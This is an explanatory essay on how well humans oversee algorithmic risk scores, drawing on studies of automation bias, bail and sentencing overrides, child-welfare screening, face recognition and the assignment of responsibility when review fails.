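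In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), each of the 1,411 participants saw 12 pairs of applicants. A third worked without a tool. Another third received grades from a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

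Participants were just as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair tool favoured neither gender, and those with the generic tool favoured men. The fair tool did not remove bias over nationality. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with a tool as without one.

Yet participants followed neither tool closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. The researchers therefore describe the pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

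This experiment is better evidence about how people act on a known flaw than about whether they can detect one, because the researchers had disclosed the bias. The generic tools were also more accurate on the applicants' data (91–92%, compared with 84.5% for the fair tools), so a participant who cared only about the payment had a reason to follow the generic tools.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why researchers find automation bias in some settings and aversion in others. Most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as reading cockpit instruments or medical scans, where a right answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Studies of aversion mostly concern forecasts, where everyone is sometimes wrong and people see the tool fail. Risk scores are forecasts, but checking whether a benefit claim is correct today is closer to diagnosis, so an office could find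 both automation bias and aversion in the same team.

### A recommendation can change the standard of evidence

People can become more willing to accept a conclusion without becoming better or worse at the task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words that included misleading clues and asked whether a particular theme was present. The language model GPT-4 supplied help that was right 70% of the time.

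One group worked without help. Three groups saw the model's yes-or-no recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation and signs of its uncertainty, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group saw no recommendation and instead explored the evidence and its uncertainty, an approach the researchers call hypothesis-driven support.

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. In this task, a lower c means that people accepted a theme on less evidence. Compared with people who worked alone, c was lower by 0.19 with the plain recommendation, 0.21 with the exploration tool added and 0.34 with the explanation. The fifth group's c did not differ significantly from that of people who worked alone.

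A shift of 0.34 would lower c from the study's baseline of 1.16 to 0.82. A hypothetical person with a d′ of 1.1 would then wrongly accept 9% of absent themes instead of 4%, and correctly accept 39% of real ones instead of 27%. In a fraud office, the same change would lead reviewers to find more fraud and accuse more innocent people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but an office that tracked only accuracy might never notice the change.

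Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but this knowledge did not affect the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were members of the public, so the finding may not hold for caseworkers who have years of practice and follow rules about proof.

### When stricter settings leave harder errors

How well reviewers catch errors also depends on which errors the system makes. A study of face recognition shows this, although in that task, unlike in risk scoring, all the evidence is in the two photographs being compared.

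Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of 801 untrained volunteers on false matches from four commercial programs. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom the software had wrongly matched and three pairs that showed the same person.

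The nine false matches were split equally among three bands of similarity. The lowest band contained errors the software makes when its threshold wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The highest contained errors it still makes when the threshold is a hundred times stricter.

| Band | False matches that volunteers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower security | 8.5% | 1.81 |
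| Medium security | between the other two | 1.70 |
| Higher security | 21% | 1.24 |

The volunteers caught 91.5% of the errors in the lowest band and 79% in the highest. The miss rate therefore more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%, which the paper's discussion wrongly describes as detection falling by more than half. A stricter threshold removes the pairs that look least alike, so the remaining false matches are the ones most likely to fool a person too.

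A strict threshold can still be a good choice, because fewer false matches get past reviewers in total. Out of a million comparisons between different people, the loosest setting would produce about 1,000 false matches, and the setting at the bottom of the highest band would produce about 10. At the miss rates above, reviewers would let through roughly 85 of the 1,000 and 2 of the 10. But an organisation that has measured its reviewers on easy errors will overestimate how many hard ones they catch.

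The four programs were similarly accurate, but some programs' errors were easier to spot than others'. In the highest band, d′ ranged from 1.06 for one program's false matches to 1.44 for another's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider this difference when choosing software.

Some conditions favoured the volunteers, who saw high-quality photographs, had no time limit and did not know what the software had decided. However, the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, and trained examiners would probably do better. The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches. They may have come to expect mismatches, because most of the pairs showed different people.

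### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County gave child-welfare staff wrong risk scores, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how experienced workers responded in real cases. Researchers could not ethically give staff wrong scores on purpose to study this.

After the county introduced its screening tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated risk from incomplete histories. The score it showed call workers, from 1 to 20, was usually equal or close to the right one but sometimes far off. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been, using data up to December 2017. They left out calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls in which the worker had a real choice, including calls from before the tool was introduced.

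The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the calls that a correctly calculated score would place in the highest-risk category, up from 58% before the tool. The software labelled these calls "mandatory screen-in", a default that requires a supervisor's approval to change.

Workers often made the right choice when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a call that belonged in the highest category whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

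Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Across most of the range, they investigated calls scored too high about as often as calls scored accurately. The exception was at the top, where they investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Reviewers declined to investigate 34% of all labelled calls and 43% of those labelled by mistake, so they must have declined less than 34% of the correctly labelled ones. These figures imply a d′, the signal detection measure of how well reviewers told wrong labels from right ones, somewhat above 0.2, where 0 means they could not tell them apart. The measure is rough, because a call that just misses the threshold may still deserve an investigation, but it suggests that wrong labels influenced reviewers considerably.

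Later events supported the workers' judgement about the low scores. Among investigated calls with scores of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, so the study does not show that workers can tell when a correctly calculated score is mistaken about a particular child. It also does not show that workers noticed a fault. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still contained the information that the software had replaced with zeros. A worker who relied mainly on those sources would have made decisions in line with the correct score without suspecting the displayed one.

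De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access to the original records was a key reason for the results. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is not clear whether newer staff, who have always had a score, would do as well.

Whether people are more likely to catch scores that are too high or too low may vary with the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. In violent crime cases, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh.

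### What is meant to help

Explanations are meant to let a reviewer see why a score is high and judge whether the reasons make sense. The experiments give little evidence that this works. In the antidepressant study, clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of the features behind it. Explanations based on prescribing rules did less damage, but the score was still 0.327, compared with 0.357 when clinicians worked alone. In the word puzzles, the version with an explanation also moved people's criterion the most. The European professionals followed the discriminatory tool even though they could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter responding to the antidepressant study, McCradden (2021) wrote that explainability may not live up to its ethical ideal.

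An accurate explanation can also strengthen a wrong conclusion. For a shift worker, the benefit tool would show that her income jumps from month to month, which is true and looks suspicious, but it would leave out her rota. Explanations may help more when the input data are wrong, because a reviewer who sees the wage the software used can compare it with the payslip. In Allegheny County, displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that it might instead have persuaded workers to stop checking the original records.

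Displays of confidence draw on the same inputs as the score. Jacobs and colleagues showed clinicians a predicted chance that the patient would stay on each drug. The chance shown for the top recommendation was always between 70% and 80%, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so it could not help clinicians spot the error. Benk and Miller gave one group explanations that included signs of uncertainty, and that group's criterion shifted more than any other's. Their design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the uncertainty signs. A display that reliably marked doubtful cases could still help reviewers decide where to look first.

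People who know about machine learning can still be poor reviewers. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The extremely familiar clinicians were more confident in their choices but less accurate. Two thirds of the recommendations were correct, so clinicians who rejected nearly all of them missed a lot of good advice.

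There is better evidence for practising the task itself. In Benk and Miller's experiment, d′ rose in every group after ten practice rounds with feedback, and it rose most in the group without a recommendation. However, people who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also lowered their criterion between practice and the test. Green and Chen's participants remained poor judges of the score's accuracy even with feedback. For face comparison, Edakoth and colleagues cite evidence that telling beginners to focus on specific features improves their accuracy, though the benefit depends on the training method.

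Many reviewers never get feedback. The professionals in the European study complained that they could not find out whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend providing such guidance, giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the results of decisions made with AI. The study did not test whether these measures work.

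Reviewers also need time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with experience in the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline marks or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops collected participants' experiences but did not measure how many errors they caught.

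De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research indicating that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance. But more time does not necessarily produce better decisions. In the word puzzles, the group that explored the evidence spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision and was no more accurate than the group with a plain recommendation, which spent 28.9 seconds. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to watching a system passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting its outputs quickly.

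Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the score prevents the score from influencing that first judgement. The office can also compare the reviewer's decisions before and after seeing the score with the eventual outcome, and calculate d′ and c for each. There is little evidence that this improves the final decision. Green and Chen tried it, and people still did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a more selective version, in which participants first predict the risk themselves and the software then determines whether to show its own prediction. The aim is to show it when it is likely to be better than the person's first answer.

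A first judgement can only be as good as the information behind it. The clearest demonstration is an experiment on an AI reviewer, so it is not direct evidence about people. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how well a Claude model could find errors planted in draft summaries of companies' accounts. The model could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
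|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The model found none of the errors when it had only the draft. When it could look up figures in the accounts, it checked the faulty line first about twice as often as chance would predict, but it still needed the original figure to find the mistake. The accounts always contained the right figure, whereas a benefit file may not mention a claimant's shifts at all.

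## When officials override a score and whether it helps

A reviewer who doubts a score can override it, but an override corrects an error only if it brings the decision closer to the facts. A caseworker who clears a flagged claim after seeing the claimant's shift rota has probably corrected an error, while one who clears it because the claimant sounded honest on the phone may have corrected an error or made a new one. The office's override statistics record both decisions the same way.

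To decide more accurately than the score, a reviewer usually needs to know a relevant fact that its inputs leave out, though a reviewer could also weigh the inputs better than a crude points table does. Reviewers may also override a score because they prefer a different threshold or want something the score does not measure, such as mercy for a young offender. These overrides can be justified, but they are not evidence that the score was wrong.

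### When review pays

The benefit office's reviewers cleared 420 of the 700 false flags and 60 of the 300 correct ones. Whether the review was worth doing depends on the harm of refusing a correct claim (W) and the harm of paying a wrong one (M). Without the review, the office could have refused all 1,000 flagged claims or paid them all.

| Policy for the 1,000 flagged claims | Correct claims refused | Wrong claims paid | Total harm |
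|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 700 | 0 | 700W |
| Review them | 280 | 60 | 280W + 60M |
| Pay them all | 0 | 300 | 300M |

Let M be the harm from a missed wrong payment and W the harm from a wrongful refusal. Leaving staff time aside, review does less harm than refusing everyone if 60M is less than 420W, which means M is less than 7W. It does less harm than paying everyone if 240M is more than 280W, which means M is more than about 1.2W. Review is therefore the least harmful of the three policies when a missed wrong payment is between about 1.2 and 7 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal.

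Counting staff time narrows that range. If M is twice W, the three policies cost 700W, 400W and 600W before staff time. Review costs 200W less than paying everyone, the next best policy, so it remains the cheapest only if each of the 1,000 reviews costs less than a fifth of the cost of a wrongful refusal.

For any values of W and M, either refusing everyone or paying everyone does at least as well as having reviewers clear flags at random.

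Knowing one relevant fact can matter more than general skill. Reviewers who cleared only the claimants with irregular shifts would cause harm of 250W + 50M, which is less than the office's present reviewers cause.

### Bail judges and the algorithm

The arithmetic above assumes that someone knows which flags were false. Courts usually do not know this, because outcomes are missing for the defendants they detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to assess judges' overrides despite these missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

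The city's tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so the researchers could evaluate the overrides by those outcomes alone.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she chooses them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

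Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested. M(algorithm) is what that share would have been if the court had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Δ is M(judge) minus M(algorithm). If a judge overrides only because she wants a different threshold, Δ is zero. A positive Δ means her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

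The researchers had to estimate M(algorithm), because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. They relied on the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with scores up to some cutoff, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending the line to a judge who releases all of them gives 16%. These figures are invented, but the researchers used this method, repeating it for many cutoffs. Without the random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

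By one estimate, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better judges differed from the others in their use of facts that the algorithm lacked. They did not override more often, and the defendants in their overrides looked much the same in the recorded data. To test the effect of the extra facts, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, leaving out anything else the judges took into account. The worse judges did worse than their imitation, but the better judges outperformed theirs, so the extra information had helped them.

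Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charges and any aggravating factors that a pretrial officer had noted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or charges of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, treating a detail that predicted little as a strong reason to override the score.

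In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Unrelated cases also affected the worse judges' decisions. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

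Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for single judges were too imprecise to identify the best tenth reliably, so a court could not give just that group more discretion. But it could use the information that the better judges looked at. For example, the reports already recorded aggravating factors, so developers could test them as inputs.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges may consider more than risk, which makes their overrides harder to interpret. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for nonviolent offenders. If the score was below a cutoff, the sentencing guidelines recommended diverting the offender from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from the recommendations. The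 score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, so the recommendation probably caused the difference. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

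Age explains some of these overrides. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. According to the working paper, the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had always followed the tool, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old with a high score out of prison may accept the prediction but still think prison is the wrong sentence.

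Other departures are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac's online appendix (2023) compares people with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Young offenders received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and Black offenders received sentences about 13% longer than others. There is an established legal reason for leniency towards the young, but not for the racial difference.

Judges also lost little predictive accuracy by ignoring the score. The appendix's figures imply that, given a randomly chosen person who reoffended and another who did not, the tool ranks the first as riskier only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A machine-learning model with many more inputs did so 59% of the time.

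To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after Virginia introduced it. Unlike this comparison, their simulation of full compliance required an assumption about how imprisoned people would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the simulation gave imprisoned people the reoffending rate of released people with the same score. The results suggested that full compliance would reduce incarceration, slightly increase reoffending and lengthen sentences for young people.

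That assumption leaves out anything useful the judges knew beyond the score. If they imprisoned the riskier people within each score band, following the score in every case would lead to more crime than the simulation predicts. The simulation therefore cannot show whether the judges' overrides were accurate.

### Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

A randomised trial can avoid much of this guesswork. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether judges saw the PSA at a defendant's first hearing, where the judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature, with no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

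Nobody can count how many defendants received bail unnecessarily, meaning that they would not have been arrested again without it. But the random assignment makes it possible to estimate how that number differs between the two groups. Both groups contain about the same share of defendants who would not be arrested again if released without bail, and each of those defendants receives either a signature release or unnecessary bail. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 defendants get a signature release and are not arrested again when judges work alone, and 620 when judges see the score. The second group must then have about 20 fewer unnecessary bail decisions per 1,000 cases.

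In the trial, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score made no significant difference to unnecessary bail, to releases followed by a new arrest, or to the two errors combined. Judges departed from the PSA's recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, and seeing the score raised their agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that seeing the score helped judges override the right recommendations.

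The researchers also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every PSA recommendation. No group in the trial worked this way, so some outcomes were missing. If a judge set bail where the PSA recommended release, nobody knows how the person would have behaved without bail. The researchers calculated the best and worst results the data allowed. Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did.

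Judges working alone were clearly preferable if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. The analysis used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases.

This result is consistent with the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so a badly chosen threshold could not worsen the algorithm's results. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including the threshold, which tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. Judges could therefore avoid more unnecessary bail than the PSA without being better at predicting who would reoffend.

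The Dane County researchers also had Llama 3, a 2024 language model, recommend bail or release, and it too was harsher than the judges. Current models are far more capable, but they would face the same limit if given only the PSA's inputs, as Llama 3 was.

In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. Imai and colleagues analysed the trial there, which covered 9,855 cases. Where the PSA favoured release without bail, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases when they did not see the recommendation and 72% when they did. Among people for whom the judges had seen a release recommendation, 14.8% of those given bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released without bail. The judges may have identified somewhat riskier people, but the raw figures cannot establish this because bail can change whether someone has the chance to reoffend.

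To go further, Imai and colleagues assumed that they could see everything that influenced the judges. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts because judges held no hearing. They decided from a file containing the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, the results of any online record search and, in half the trial's cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained these materials and used a language model to turn the officers' accounts into data, so that they could compare defendants with similar files but different decisions. The method would still fail if, for example, a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

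### Child protection and college admissions

Outside the courts, there is more evidence about whether staff follow scores than about whether their overrides are right. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers often made good decisions when a technical fault gave them scores that were too low. Lee and colleagues describe separate research on the same office by Cheng and colleagues, which found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced this gap to 9%. This shows that their discretion changed the outcome, though a smaller gap does not necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate.

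Discretion can also widen racial gaps. A Kentucky bail reform set a default decision for each risk level, but the median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Lee and colleagues cite research by the economist Alex Albright, who found that judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

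Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a university for which they had built two models. The university had stopped requiring test scores and was receiving more applications, so it gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 to help them decide where to focus. The researchers randomly chose which model supplied the score for each of 19,545 applications, so chance determined whether each file carried the higher or lower score.

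Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, even when the models' scores differed widely. This design measures only whether the score changes the decision, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes but cannot show whether the officers chose well. In admissions, there may be no single right answer to compare their decisions with.

The officers had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background. They may have found these more useful than the score, or they may hardly have looked at the score. Either way, the score had little effect on decisions, so an arbitrary choice between models did little harm to applicants, but the score also did little to improve the decisions.

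### Systems that staff rarely override

Some officials almost always do what the software recommends. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied how the system worked in practice. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again, and officers can raise the risk level it calculates. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined VioGén in 2022.

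*Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article, describes a third case, the tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use when deciding whether to detain people. The article also gives override rates for Virginia.

| Setting | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| | Detain | 54% |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Divert from prison | 57% |
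| | Do not divert | 27% |
| Bail, Utah, PSA shown | Release without bail | 72% |
| | Anything stricter | 16% |
| Immigration detention, ICE | Detain | Almost never |
| Job-seeker profiles, Poland | Any profile | Under 1% |
| Partner violence, Spain (VioGén) | Any risk level | About 5% |

A low override rate does not by itself prove that review has failed. If a tool were right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override it in 1% of cases. But no tool that predicts human behaviour comes close to that accuracy, and a Polish clerk who spoke to a job seeker would often have learned something the questionnaire had missed.

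### Why some officials override and others do not

Polish staff gave lack of time as one reason for leaving the profile unchanged. An override takes longer than agreement if the employee has to gather facts, write a justification or find a supervisor. But time pressure does not always lead to deference. The mid-Atlantic judges also worked quickly, yet rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

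Unlike some other officials, judges don't need anyone to approve their rulings before they take effect. *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests that ICE officers may follow detention recommendations because they lack this independence. Polish clerks feared trouble from their superiors if they changed a profile, and some regarded the algorithm as more objective than they were. Managers can also make a score easy to ignore. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, some Virginia judges said that nobody had trained them to use the tool, and others that there were no diversion programmes to send people to.

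Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, observed pretrial officers, who prepare risk reports for judges, and attributed their overrides to a mix of personal, professional and organisational pressures. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

Fear of blame can explain why officials' overrides tend to be harsher than the score recommends. The public may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a detained defendant would have behaved perfectly. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that wrongly releasing someone has larger consequences for them than wrongly detaining someone.

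Blame affects how sure reviewers want to be before overriding a score. If both errors are equally harmful, a benefits caseworker should clear any flag that is more likely to be false than correct. But if the caseworker expects ten times as much trouble for letting a wrong payment through as for refusing a correct claim, it is safer for them to clear only flags they are at least 91% sure are false (10 ÷ 11).

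A recommendation can shift blame away from the official who follows it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this by treating the recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it, separate from any information it contains. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright tested the idea on bail judges who received the same predictions throughout but an explicit recommendation only in some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation gives judges "cover", because a mistake has less serious consequences for them if the tool had recommended the same decision.

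This protection also applies to harsh recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had presumably not become temporarily better at assessing risk. However, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that scores that misrepresent risks can damage the legitimacy of the officials who use them. A judge who worries about this has a reason to rely less on the tool.

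Independence and protection from blame affect how often officials override a score, but officials also need the right facts to override it correctly. The mid-Atlantic judges all had the same freedom to overrule the algorithm and received the same kind of report, yet only about one in ten used that information well enough to outperform the algorithm. A Polish clerk who didn't fear a supervisor would still have needed time to ask the job seeker what the questionnaire had left out.

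## Who is responsible when review fails

A Polish clerk who left a wrong profile unchanged made the last decision in the case, but other people had designed the questionnaire and set the clerk's workload. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), on human oversight, reports that some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides. Responsibility for the mistake depends on what each of these people controlled and could have known.

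### Who owes what

An organisation that knows its tool cannot detect missing context should not take a lack of warnings as a sign that the scores are right. Somebody has to look for the errors by other means. In the invented benefit office, people divide that work according to what each of them controls.

| | Controls | Owes the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Inputs, target, tests, what the screen shows | A plain account of what the inputs leave out, and a way to look behind the score |
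| Office | Whether to use the tool, the threshold, what follows a flag | Random audits, and a halt if review does not correct the errors |
| Managers | Time, training, performance targets | Enough time to phone claimants, and protection for staff who override |
| Reviewer | The decision on one claim | An honest search for the facts the tool lacks |

The reviewer's duty depends on the other people responsible for the system. If managers allow four minutes a file, reviewers will not have time to phone the claimant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that before using a system, operators should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers owe them a system they can check. A pilot who inspects an aircraft before take-off still relies on engineers and mechanics, and if one of them made a mistake, that person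 may be responsible.

### When a reviewer can fairly take the blame

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this test, and so does a workplace that ignores objections.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
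- Self-control, or agency: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Someone who is exhausted may lack this, as may someone whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

The first three conditions, power, knowledge and self-control, are enough to make someone morally responsible. Effective oversight also requires the fourth. A racist reviewer who marks down good university applicants meets the first three, so he is fully responsible for the harm, but his oversight is not effective.

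Suppose four caseworkers each refuse a shift worker's correct claim after the tool flags it. Anna sees only the tool's inputs and cannot contact the claimant, so she lacks epistemic access. Ben phones the claimant, learns about the shifts and tries to clear the flag, but his supervisor blocks him, so he lacks causal power. Carla is at the end of a double shift and can no longer concentrate. Dan is the only one who is clearly responsible, because he has the time, the phone number and the authority to clear the flag, and knows that a call often settles such cases, but does not bother to make one.

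Someone is still responsible for the refusal in Anna, Ben and Carla's cases. Ben's supervisor had the power to act and the information Ben gave her. Sterz and colleagues accept that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, so blaming Dan would not excuse a manager who knew that staff were skipping calls and did nothing. They also warn against treating their account as a legal test, because legal definitions of responsibility vary.

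Holding reviewers to account can backfire. A caseworker who expects to explain her decisions may read files more carefully. But if she has to write a report only when she overrides a score, she may leave a wrong one alone for fear that her reasons will not satisfy anyone. Reviewers may also see their duties as conflicting. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfair rankings.

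### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions apply to one person at one moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask instead whether a whole system of people and software is under meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. They adapt a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first test is tracking, which requires the arrangement to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The benefit tool fails similarly with the shift workers, because it would flag a claimant with fluctuating income whether or not shifts explained the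 fluctuations. If a caseworker phones the claimant and acts on the answer, the office as a whole can pass the test even though the software alone does not.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who could not control the car but had chosen to drink. If Dan had skipped the training that explained fluctuating income, his ignorance would not excuse him.

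A responsibility gap opens when the people who understand a system's limits are not the people who accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the benefit office, the developers may know that the form omits shifts and assume that reviewers will ask about them. The managers may accept responsibility for refusals but believe that the tool has already taken working hours into account. Telling the managers about the omission would close the gap with very little effort.

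Meaningful control does not guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. An office that chooses a harsh rule and applies it exactly may also meet both conditions for such control.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame often goes to the person closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technical system instead, at the expense of a human operator who had limited control over it.

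Her first case is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

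Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. But the commission also found systemic problems, and it later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a clogged pipe and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

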